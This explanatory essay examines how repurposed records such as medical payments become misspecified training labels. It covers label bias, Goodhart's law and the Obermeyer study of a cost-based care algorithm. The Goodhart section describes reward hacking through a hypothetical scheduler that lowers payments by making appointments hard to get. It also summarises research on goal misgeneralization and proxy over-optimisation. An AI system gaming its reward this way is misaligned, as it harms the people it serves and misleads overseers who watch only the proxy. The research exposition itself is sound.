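# Repurposed data as a source of misspecified objectives in deployed AI

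## What is repurposed data, and how does it become an AI system's objective?

Repurposed data are records that people made for one purpose, such as paying a bill or enforcing a law, and that developers later use to train an AI model for another. For example, a hospital may want to find its sickest patients so that nurses can call them before they get worse. It has no file that rates how sick each patient is, but it does have years of payment records kept for billing. Its analysts therefore train a model to predict next year's payments and give the nurses the names of the patients with the highest predictions. The model may predict payments very well, but how well it finds the sickest patients depends on how closely payments follow sickness, which the training doesn't check.

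Sickness is the *construct* here, the thing one wants to know or improve. Payment is the *proxy*, a recorded quantity used in place of the construct. Next year's payment also becomes the *label* once the analysts train the model to predict it. *Objective misspecification* is a mismatch between what a system is trained to predict or maximise and what its designers or users want.

### From label to objective

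In supervised learning, the developer supplies examples, each with features X (such as age, past visits and prescriptions) and a label Y. A loss function assigns each wrong prediction a number, larger for worse errors, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over the examples. If the label is payment and the loss is the squared error, the best possible model returns E[Y | X], the average payment among patients who share the same features. The loss does not measure how sick those patients are. More data or a larger network will bring the model closer to that average, but the label determines what is being averaged.

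*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a common practice in which developers who cannot observe their ideal target pick a reasonable proxy and then evaluate the model as if the proxy were the target. The paper calls this brittle because the result depends heavily on the choice of proxy, and because nobody knows what score against a proxy should count as good enough.

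*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates two steps that developers usually treat as one. A measurement step specifies how the available records relate to the construct, and a prediction step trains a model on the result. Developers who adopt a column of data as the label without an explicit measurement step still make an assumption about measurement, usually that the proxy and the construct are the same. The paper lists five published methods for combining human and machine decisions that make this assumption. Developers can score the prediction step on records held out of training, but they can't score the measurement step that way, because those records also contain payments rather than the construct.

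Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of correct answers. The model acts and receives a number called the *reward signal*, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. In a video game, the developer can use the score as the reward. No rule exists for scoring how helpful a chatbot's answer is, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on records of which answers people preferred, and use its output as the reward.

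The standard version, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives each answer a score. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the model assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choices people made. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

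The label therefore affects the language model indirectly. Recorded choices determine the reward model, which determines what the language model maximises. Lambert describes reward models as "proxy objectives" and cautions that the preferred answer is better only than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong.

### Designed data and left-behind data

The distinction that matters most for labels of this kind is between designed and organic data, which Robert Groves, then director of the US Census Bureau, drew in *“Designed Data” and “Organic Data”* (2011). Designed data come from surveys and censuses, whose questions are written for a use chosen in advance. Organic data are what systems record as they run, such as search entries, scanned purchases and mouse clicks. Groves compared these systems to typewriters with an unknown set of keys disabled. They capture some behaviour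 and miss the rest, and the user of the data does not know what is missing. In the hospital's case, a patient who felt ill but stayed at home generated no payment.

Payment records are adequate as records of payment, and the problem described above arises when they are used for a different purpose. It hardly arises when an insurer trains a model on past payments to forecast its own spending, because that use is close to the original one. Data designed to measure something can also measure it poorly, as a badly written exam does.

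Developers mostly use left-behind data because it already exists, while designed data is expensive and getting harder to collect. The Census Bureau (2025) reports that response to its surveys is declining while digital data that could supplement or replace them is growing rapidly. It adds that low response has forced statistical agencies in some countries to withhold figures. For language models, Lambert puts a small contract for paid comparisons of answers at about $500,000, typically with six weeks of deliveries, and expects the buyer to discard a good part of the early batches. Meanwhile, ordinary users press thumbs-up buttons as they use the product. Users of the image generator Midjourney choose the picture they want from several, and the company trains on that choice.

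Having more data can be a sound reason to use repurposed data, as well as a convenient one. An online advertiser wants purchases, but few people who see an advertisement buy anything, so purchase data is scarce. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) points out that in such cases a model trained on a more plentiful proxy can do better than one trained on the outcome itself. This holds only while the proxy is closely related to purchases, which is again a question about measurement.

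Less is documented about how developers weigh these things in practice. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen their labels. The participants wanted a label that was valid, but also simple, cheap, usable at other sites and easy to predict. They compromised on validity to meet the other criteria. One participant would decide whether to proceed with a project by whether the model reached 0.7 on a standard accuracy measure (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect), but nobody had a comparable cut-off for validity. Another suggested predicting whether applicants' college grades would exceed a 3.0 average because other teams had used that threshold. Some of the compromises were sensible. For example, a developer of a mathematics tutoring platform declined to ask for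 more tests because testing takes time away from teaching. The interviewers recruited through their own professional networks, so the study shows how such choices are made but not how often. Its explanation is still plausible: predictive accuracy can be reported as a single number, while validity has to be argued for.

### What measurement theory asks of a label

That argument has a long tradition in the social sciences, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought it to machine learning. The paper starts from the premise that every measurement, even of height, rests on assumptions. A ruler gives the true height plus some error, and if the errors are too high as often as they are too low, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so the error depends on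 gender and averaging does not remove it.

Socioeconomic status cannot be measured directly. A researcher who uses income in its place assumes both that status equals income and that the income figure is right. Jacobs and Wallach show how the income figure itself can be wrong. The UK's Universal Credit benefit system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window that started with the claim. Two monthly salaries of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could fall into one window, and the system would then treat the claimant as earning £2,000 a month and cut the benefit.

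They test such assumptions under two headings. *Construct reliability* asks whether similar inputs give similar outputs at different times, provided the construct itself has not changed. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave one New York teacher with 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe the teaching changed that much. Repurposed records will often pass this test. A billing system that always charges the same amount for the same procedure is reliable, but that doesn't establish what the amount indicates about the patient.

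*Construct validity* concerns whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and treat each as a matter of degree. The table applies these aspects to income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, mostly using Jacobs and Wallach's examples.

| Aspect | Question | Income as a proxy for socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes: a chief executive ranks above a barista |
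| Content validity | Do they cover the whole construct and only the construct? | No: wealth, education and occupation are missing |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with established measures of the same construct? | Partly; the disagreements point to what is missing |
| Discriminant validity | Do they track some other construct more than they should? | A perfect correlation with gender would be a warning |
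| Predictive validity | Do they predict related things that were no part of the measurement? | Somewhat, for example purchasing behaviour |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they bear out what researchers already believe about the construct? | Mostly; wealthy students with low incomes but good health are an exception |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on them? | Universal Credit claimants lost money they were entitled to |

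A payment model has predictive validity as a measure of sickness only if its scores predict something outside the billing system that should accompany sickness, such as blood pressure. Accuracy on held-out payments is easy to confuse with predictive validity, but it shows only that the model predicts payments. Tests of convergent validity can also mislead, because two models trained on the same kind of flawed record will tend to agree. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security.

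Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues object that measurement theory describes a researcher who defines the construct, designs a test and only then collects data, whereas a data scientist starts with existing data. This is a fair description of how data scientists work, and it explains why advice to design better measurements often goes unused. The objection is weaker against the seven questions, because a developer can ask all of them about a column of data that somebody else filled in years ago. The systems that Jacobs and Wallach examine were also already in use.

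### Constructs nobody can observe, and facts nobody recorded

Socioeconomic status and health need are abstractions that cannot be measured directly. A blood test can establish whether someone has diabetes, but the developer of a risk model often has only a diagnosis or a survey answer to work with, as in an example from *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024). *Predicting with Proxies* (2018) notes that a diagnosis code in hospital records is itself a proxy, and that its errors depend on which patients visit often. The paper adds that surveying patients would give more reliable outcomes but costs too much to do for more than a small group.

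If the construct is diabetes, the hospital can test a few hundred patients and compare the results with its codes, which may be enough to expose the problem. For health need, it can only bring in more proxies and argue from the pattern they form. Crime falls between these cases. An offence is an event that somebody could have witnessed, but *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes the risk of true offending as difficult and perhaps impossible to estimate directly, partly because unreported crimes never enter the records.

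Some writers would keep the word "proxy" for a label that is a different kind of thing from the target, such as cost in place of severity. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues for this narrower use because all measurement involves some stand-in, so a word covering every case would hide the problem specific to labels like cost. It adds that even a label of the right kind can differ from the target. Doctors may want to know how ill a patient would be under other circumstances, but the records show only how ill the patient was. A drawback of the narrower use is that it could exclude a diabetes code, which looks like the same kind of thing as diabetes but still depends on who went to see a doctor.

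### Other errors that look similar

The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues devised and Guerdan and colleagues recommend, helps isolate the error. Here, the test is to imagine that the hospital had an oracle that predicted every patient's payments perfectly, and then consider which of the nurses' concerns would remain. The oracle would remove any fault that came from too little data or a weak model, but the gap between payment and sickness would not change. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from mismeasured proxies is harder to detect than bias from other mechanisms. One reason is that the routine accuracy check compares the model's predictions with the faulty label itself.

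A sample is unrepresentative when the data include the wrong mix of people. A model trained only on city patients may fail in the countryside, and adding rural patients would help. But if the data record payments rather than sickness, even including every patient in the country would not fix that. Both faults can occur together, as in bail decisions, where courts can observe re-arrest only among the defendants they released.

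Random label noise consists of errors in individual entries that cancel out over many entries. If a clerk's typing errors average zero for every kind of patient, the average recorded payment for patients with the same features still equals their average true payment, and a model can learn it from a large dataset. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that under independent noise like this, giving the model more features will in general still improve its predictions of the truth. With *label bias*, where the relation between proxy and construct differs systematically between groups or situations, an extra feature can improve predictions of the proxy and make predictions of the truth worse. Systematic error does not always cause this problem. If every bill were recorded at half its proper amount, the ranking of patients would not change. Designed labels can also contain structured error. *From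 Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces annotators' mistakes to ambiguous items and lasting personal tendencies as well as to momentary distraction.

The last confusion is with *goal misgeneralization*, in which the objective is correct but the model learns something else that happened to fit it in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, a partner bot always knew the order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, even though the reward was still correct and repeatedly penalised the agent for doing so.

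The two failures therefore need different remedies. In another of their experiments, an agent had to collect apples and pick up shields only for protection from monsters. When trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included quiet periods, fixed this. Wider experience worked because the reward already favoured the right behaviour. Training the hospital's model on a wider range of patients would only make it better at predicting payments. The two failures can also occur together. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, developers can specify the wrong goal, and the system can then generalise badly from it.

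## How does a record made for one purpose distort what a model learns?

The hospital records a payment after a chain of events. A patient feels ill, gets an appointment and sees a doctor, the doctor orders a test or treatment, and a clerk enters a charge. Sickness starts the chain, but distance, money, habit and other people's judgement affect whether it ends in a payment. Records of arrests, complaints and clicks depend on similar chains. Five main kinds of distortion affect these records, and a single record can have several of them.

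### Five routes from event to record

People have unequal access to the places that produce records. A patient who lives far from a clinic or cannot take time off work leaves fewer records than an equally sick patient who lives nearby. Reporting rates also differ widely where access is formally equal, as with complaint lines that any resident can call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied 223,416 public requests to New York City's parks department about street trees. After adjusting for the type of incident, they found that people reported problems at three times the rate in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. Reporting rates were also higher in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger white population.

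The reporting rate, λ, is the average number of reports a problem attracts per unit of time while it lasts. In the basic model, a problem that lasts for time T has a probability of 1 − e^(−λT) of being reported at least once. If λT were 1 in Queens and 3 in Manhattan, the city would have records of 63% of the problems in Queens and 95% of those in Manhattan.

Discretion can also distort what a model learns, because somebody often decides whether an event becomes a record. A police officer, for example, decides whether to write a ticket. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that measured actual speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that ticketing still differed between neighbourhoods after adjusting for speeding. In medicine, doctors decide whom to test, and developers often label untested patients as healthy, since a model trained only on tested patients might apply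 to very few people. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examined 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients in a widely used hospital dataset. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. Assuming that untested patients are healthy is therefore riskier for Black patients than for White patients, although the difference in testing doesn't prove that doctors treated equally sick patients differently.

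Payments and penalties give people a reason to make more or fewer records. If a diagnosis code raises a hospital's payment, staff may record a more serious condition than the patient has, a practice known as upcoding. A hospital fined for each infection its patients catch has a reason to test for infections less often. Unlike access and discretion, payment can produce records of things that never happened.

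The interface determines what people can click on or rate. A viewer cannot click on a film that the service never displays, so the lack of a click is not evidence of dislike. People will also press a button by accident if it is placed where their thumbs often land.

Finally, earlier decisions leave some outcomes unobserved. A bank learns whether a borrower defaults only if it makes the loan. Guerdan and colleagues give an example from child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in the cases staff chose to investigate. Developers introduce errors when they fill in these missing outcomes with "no".

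### What a perfect model learns from imperfect records

One formula covers most of this. Suppose that a condition is either present or absent in each person, and that each person either has a record of it or does not. The *recording rate* r(x) is the probability that a true case leaves a record, among people with features x. The false-record rate f(x) is the probability that a record appears although the condition is absent. A record must come either from a true case or from a false one, so the two probabilities add up:

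P(recorded | x) = r(x) P(true | x) + f(x) (1 − P(true | x))

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove an equivalent formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. The left-hand side is what a model learns from unlimited data if it makes no errors of its own. Poor access and sparing use of discretion lower r, upcoding raises f, and an interface that never shows an item sets r to zero for that item.

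If r and f are the same for everyone, the formula gives a simple result for any two people x and x′:

P(recorded | x) − P(recorded | x′) = (r − f) × [P(true | x) − P(true | x′)]

When r is larger than f, the difference in risk between two patients shrinks but keeps its sign, so the ranking survives. When r equals f, the records contain no information about the condition, and when r is smaller, the ranking reverses. With r at 90% and f at 10%, for example, true risks of 20% and 30% appear in the records as 26% and 34%. A hospital that can call a hundred patients would still call the hundred at highest risk. But to call everyone with a true risk above 20%, it would have to set its cutoff at 26%, which it can work out only if it knows r and f. As Menon and colleagues show, when errors are equally likely in both directions, 50% is the only cutoff that doesn't change.

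When r or f differs between people, the order can change as well. Suppose that 20% of the patients in each of two groups, A and B, need extra care. The hospital's files record the need for 90% of those patients in group A and 60% in group B, and there are no false records, so f is zero. The formula then reduces to the recording rate times the true probability, the form that *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives for data of this kind. A perfect model therefore learns a risk of 0.9 × 20% = 18% for group A and 0.6 × 20% = 12% for group B. If the hospital calls everyone above 15% and group is the model's only feature, it calls all of group A and nobody in group B. Group B's true rate would have to be above 25% for its patients to be called, compared with about 17% for group A.

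Ordinary practice can produce a recording rate of 60%. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but may store only the positive results. The recording rate is then the chance of a test multiplied by the chance that a positive result is stored. If doctors test 80% of the patients in need and store 75% of the positive results, r is 60%.

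### Why more data does not help

With 100 patients from group B, the estimate of their recorded need has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 patients, it falls to about 0.3 points. Both estimates centre on 12%, but their actual need is 20%. Group B might land above the cutoff by luck with the small sample, but almost certainly not with the large one.

The records also don't show how many cases are missing. A recorded rate of 12% could come from a true rate of 20% with 60% of cases recorded, or from a true rate of 12% with every case recorded. Liu and colleagues prove that, for city complaints, someone who sees only the first report of each problem cannot tell a neighbourhood with few fallen trees from one whose residents seldom call. They used duplicate reports to distinguish the two. Once one caller has established that a problem exists, the number of further calls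 indicates how readily people there report problems. Hospital and police files rarely contain a second count like this.

Deleting the column that identifies the group would help in the worked example if no other feature revealed the group. If the groups were equally large, the model would then assign 15% to everyone. In practice, other features usually do reveal the group. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth, and created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting an average of b points from women's. They trained models on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a document, and left out the gender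 field.

Their theory predicts that the model will inherit the gap in the labels multiplied by a factor for how strongly the features reveal gender, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). They measured a factor of 0.91, so an artificial gap of two points in the labels adds about 1.8 points to the gap in the model's predictions. The arithmetic is unusually simple because the bias in this experiment depended only on gender. Real evaluators may favour men in some kinds of application and not in others.

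### When unequal recording leaves the ranking intact

Some differences in recording do less damage than this. If there are no false records and the recording rate stays level or rises as true risk rises, the rate of recorded cases, which is the product of the two, still ranks people correctly by risk. Sensible triage has roughly this effect, because doctors tend to test the patients who look sickest. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in New York, where people reported hazardous problems at substantially higher rates than minor ones.

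Chang and colleagues analyzed what happens when doctors test two groups of patients at different rates. If the groups have the same mix of symptoms and the same link between symptoms and disease, the model performs equally well for both because it cannot tell them apart. If symptoms are more common in one group, under-testing that higher-risk group hides many cases and opens a gap in performance, while under-testing the lower-risk group does not necessarily do so. If the same symptoms indicate different levels of risk in the two groups, as can happen with heart attacks in women and men, the gap closes only when the testing rule follows each group's own pattern of risk.

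They checked this in simulations, measuring performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Even when the lower-risk group went untested so often that nearly all its cases disappeared from the labels, the AUC for the two groups differed by at most 0.01. The gaps were a little larger, 0.04 to 0.06, when the model compared patients from different groups. The proofs and simulations assume that the features fully determine who has the disease, which is rarely true in a hospital, so the real conditions for a harmless difference are probably narrower. Even under those conditions, only the ranking would be correct, and the risk figures would still be too low.

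### Decisions that change the outcome

The formula treats the true condition as settled before anyone makes a record, but often a decision changes that condition first. Guerdan and colleagues represent these cases in a causal diagram with five elements. X is the set of features the model receives. Z is what a human decision-maker can see but the model cannot, such as how a patient sounds on the telephone. D is the decision, Y* is the construct and Y is the proxy. Arrows show that X and Z influence D and that, in many applications, D influences Y* and Y.

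More can go wrong when those last arrows exist. A model that estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph has no effect on the calories, so the only concern is whether the label measures them properly. Decisions about bail, loans and medical treatment affect the outcomes the models predict, which makes four more errors possible. The table applies all five to the hospital whose nurses call high-risk patients.

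| Error | How it arises | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Y differs systematically from Y* | Payments miss sick patients who stay at home |
| Intervention effects | D changes Y* and Y | Patients who got calls last year stayed well, so their files suggest low risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only for the decision actually taken | Nobody sees how those patients would have done without a call |
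| Selection bias | X or Z influenced earlier decisions | Nurses mostly called city patients, so the uncalled patients in the data are mostly rural |
| Confounding | Z influenced both the decision and the outcome | Nurses called patients who sounded breathless, which the files do not mention |

A successful intervention can make the people it helped look low-risk. A model trained on last year's files would give low scores to the patients whom the hospital's calls had kept well, and the hospital might then stop calling the people it was helping most. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models fitted to observed outcomes underestimate the risk of high-risk people who respond well to help. The hospital needs to know how ill a patient will become if nobody calls, and a bank needs to know whether an applicant will default if it makes the loan. Predicting past outcomes is not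 enough for either, because each needs to know what would happen under a particular decision.

The framework helps a developer list what could be wrong with a label, but it can't establish how large each error is. It also covers only single decisions supported by a predictive model, not reinforcement learning or text generation. It doesn't model feedback over time, such as when police patrol areas with many past arrests and so make more arrests there.

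### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Developers usually give a model every feature they have, on the reasoning that useless ones will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove exactly when label bias makes this a mistake. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z an extra one. The simple model predicts E[Y′ | X] and the complex model predicts E[Y′ | X, Z], each the best possible prediction of the proxy from its features. Their theorem gives the difference between the two models' mean squared errors on the *true* outcome, which one can write as:

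error of complex model − error of simple model = V − 2C

V measures how much the extra feature moves the predictions. It is the variance of the complex model's predictions among people with the same X, averaged over all values of X. C measures whether the extra feature moves the predictions in the right direction. It is the covariance between the complex model's predictions and the true outcome among people with the same X, also averaged over all values of X.

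If the proxy were identical to the truth, C would equal V and the extra feature would reduce the error by V, which is the usual argument for adding it. V is never negative, so if C is zero or negative, the extra feature makes the model worse whenever it changes the predictions. A feature that points in the right direction, with a positive C, still makes the model worse if C is less than half of V.

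For a single feature that enters the prediction linearly, a simpler rule is to leave it out if, among people who are alike in the other features, it correlates with the proxy and the truth in opposite directions, or does not correlate with the truth at all.

In policing data, a feature can correlate positively with future arrests but negatively with future offending. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where police make more arrests per offence. That person has probably offended less and, if behaviour persists, will probably offend less in future, but is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrests therefore raises this person's score when it should lower it.

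Zanger-Tishler and colleagues model this with equations in which arrests depend on behaviour and neighbourhood. Suppose each of these links has a strength of 0.4, past and future behaviour have a covariance of 0.4, and neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Among people with equal past arrests, heavier neighbourhood policing then has a covariance of +0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future offending. Errors are scaled so that guessing the average for everyone gives a squared error of 1. Adding neighbourhood to a model based on past arrests lowers its error on future arrests from 0.95 to 0.84 but raises its error on future offending from 0.98 to 1.14, which is worse than guessing the average. If neighbourhood affects behaviour strongly enough, the model that includes it predicts offending better than the one that omits it.

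The researchers then used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The complex model used age, the number of past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area, while the simple model used only the first two. Both learned to predict real re-arrests. Nobody has data on true reoffending, so they simulated it, with a parameter ρ for how area relates to offending among people of the same age and arrest record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the simulated chance of reoffending is about 43% outside the heavily policed areas. Inside them it is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is +1. The simple model ranked people better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The simulation cannot settle whether a court should use the neighbourhood, because that depends on ρ, which is missing from the court's data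 and cannot be inferred from better accuracy on re-arrest.

The researchers could check the health demonstration against a better measure of the truth. Both models learned to predict future medical costs from a synthetic dataset designed to resemble real patient records. The complex model used 150 predictors, while the simple one used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic variables such as race, sex and age. The researchers then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simple model enrolled more of these high-needs patients than the complex model did, and more Black patients, whether a care programme had room for a few patients or for 20,000. This is good evidence that the effect can matter at realistic scale. However, the check relies on recorded diagnoses, which are also a proxy for health needs, though a closer one than cost.

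Isley and colleagues fairly criticize the theorem for not providing a way to choose the features, since the sign of C depends on the true outcome, which the developer lacks. In practice, the theorem mainly shifts the burden of argument. Developers need a reason beyond higher accuracy on the proxy to include a feature such as past spending or postcode, which has no obvious bearing on sickness or offending.

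### Goodhart's law and the cost of optimising hard

The errors described so far would exist even if nobody acted on the predictions. Another error arises when a system is used to raise or lower the proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being good once people aim at it.

One reason is that a system that acts can change r and f in the recording formula, while a model that only predicts takes them as given. Suppose that the hospital rewards an automated scheduling system for lowering next year's payments. The system could earn the same reward by keeping patients healthy or by making appointments hard to get, which lowers r but leaves sick patients just as sick. The second strategy is an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its intended purpose.

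In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. First, picking the cases with the highest scores also picks those whose scores are too high by chance. Second, a relation between the measure and the goal that held under ordinary conditions may fail at extremes that nobody has observed. Third, the measure may accompany the goal without causing it, so raising the measure leaves the goal unchanged. Fourth, other people may learn how the measure works and exploit it. The first mechanism affects even a system that only selects, so the distinction between a fixed error and a loss from optimisation is not perfectly sharp.

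*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal result about systems whose objectives include only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. In its model, more of each attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. In one example, a recommender's designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The objective contains only revenue and engagement quality because diversity and well-being are hard to measure.

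Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, and nothing can fall below zero. True utility is then about 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes it scores, all four eventually reach 5 and utility peaks at 20. The system continues because its proxy objective is still rising. It stops when revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, which leaves utility at about 14.1, lower than at the start. The proxy rose throughout, from 4 to 10 to 14.1, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady improvement.

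The first theorem generalises the end point by showing that, if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective. The second theorem assumes that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, for any level of utility, however low, and any proxy that omits an attribute, there is a minimum for that attribute low enough that full optimisation brings utility to that level or below. Diminishing returns from each attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to satisfy the assumption.

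These results assume that the system optimises a fixed objective without limit. They do not imply that a little optimisation is harmful, and in the example it helps until the halfway mark. Eventual loss is also no longer guaranteed if the system can hold the missing attributes at their starting values, or if a person can revise the objective often enough as conditions change. Both remedies require somebody to track diversity and well-being, which the designer left out because they were hard to measure.

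## What happens when medical spending stands in for medical need?

The hospital in the examples above has real counterparts. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals across the United States used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted medical costs, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The paper did not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, which the health services company Optum sells.

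Researchers usually have to study commercial algorithms without access to the data behind them. In this case they had the inputs, the label, the scores and the patients' later medical records, so they could trace the bias to its source.

### How the algorithm allocated care

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals ration places. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply risk-prediction tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

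The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background data to the patient's primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

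The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. All were insured, most through commercial insurers and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The researchers linked each score to the patient's electronic health record for the year the algorithm was predicting. The diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings in those records gave them measures of health that were separate from the bills.

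### Comparing patients with the same score

The test takes patients with the same score, divides them by race and compares their health. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, a score that represents need equally well for both groups should satisfy:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients.

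A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers repeated the comparison with clinical measurements. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure (by 5.7 mmHg) and higher HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar (by 0.6 percentage points). Based on earlier clinical research, they estimated that differences of this size correspond to mortality differences of 7.6% and 30% respectively. Kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol were also worse. A patient still has to see a doctor to get a blood test, but the result doesn't depend on how anyone codes it. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the gap in the count of conditions is probably smaller than the real gap in illness.

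The researchers then simulated reassigning the programme's places, keeping the total number the same. They compared a White patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

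That second figure measures the disparity and doesn't forecast what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation used patients' actual conditions in the year being predicted, information that no algorithm has in advance. It also moved places only from White patients to Black patients and never reordered patients within either group.

### Why the usual checks missed it

A developer would normally check whether predicted costs match actual costs, and perhaps whether they match equally well for each group. This algorithm passed both checks. At the median score, later medical costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

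Black patients cost less than White patients who were equally sick. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among those with the same specific conditions. Comparing average costs would not have exposed this gap, because Black patients were sicker overall, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2, and therefore cost more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540.

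Suppose, as a simplified example, that each chronic condition adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly bill, and that Black patients' bills are $1,800 lower than White patients' at every level of illness. White patients with three conditions then cost $9,000, while Black patients with three conditions cost $7,200. Black patients' bills reach $9,000 at an average of 3.6 conditions, so an algorithm that predicts bills perfectly gives these patients the same score as White patients with three.

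Drawing on earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower spending. First, race and income are correlated, and poorer patients find it harder to use care even when insured, because of distance, transport, work and childcare. Second, race can affect care directly, through discrimination or the relationship between doctor and patient. In an Oakland trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, those with Black doctors accepted significantly more of the preventive care they were offered. Other studies have found that Black patients trust the health system less and that some doctors misjudge Black patients' tolerance for pain. The hospital data can't establish how much each of these factors contributed.

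Black patients' spending also differed in kind, with lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Some of their bills therefore came from illnesses that had already become severe, which the programme was supposed to prevent.

### What changed when the label changed

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race as an input. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

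| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

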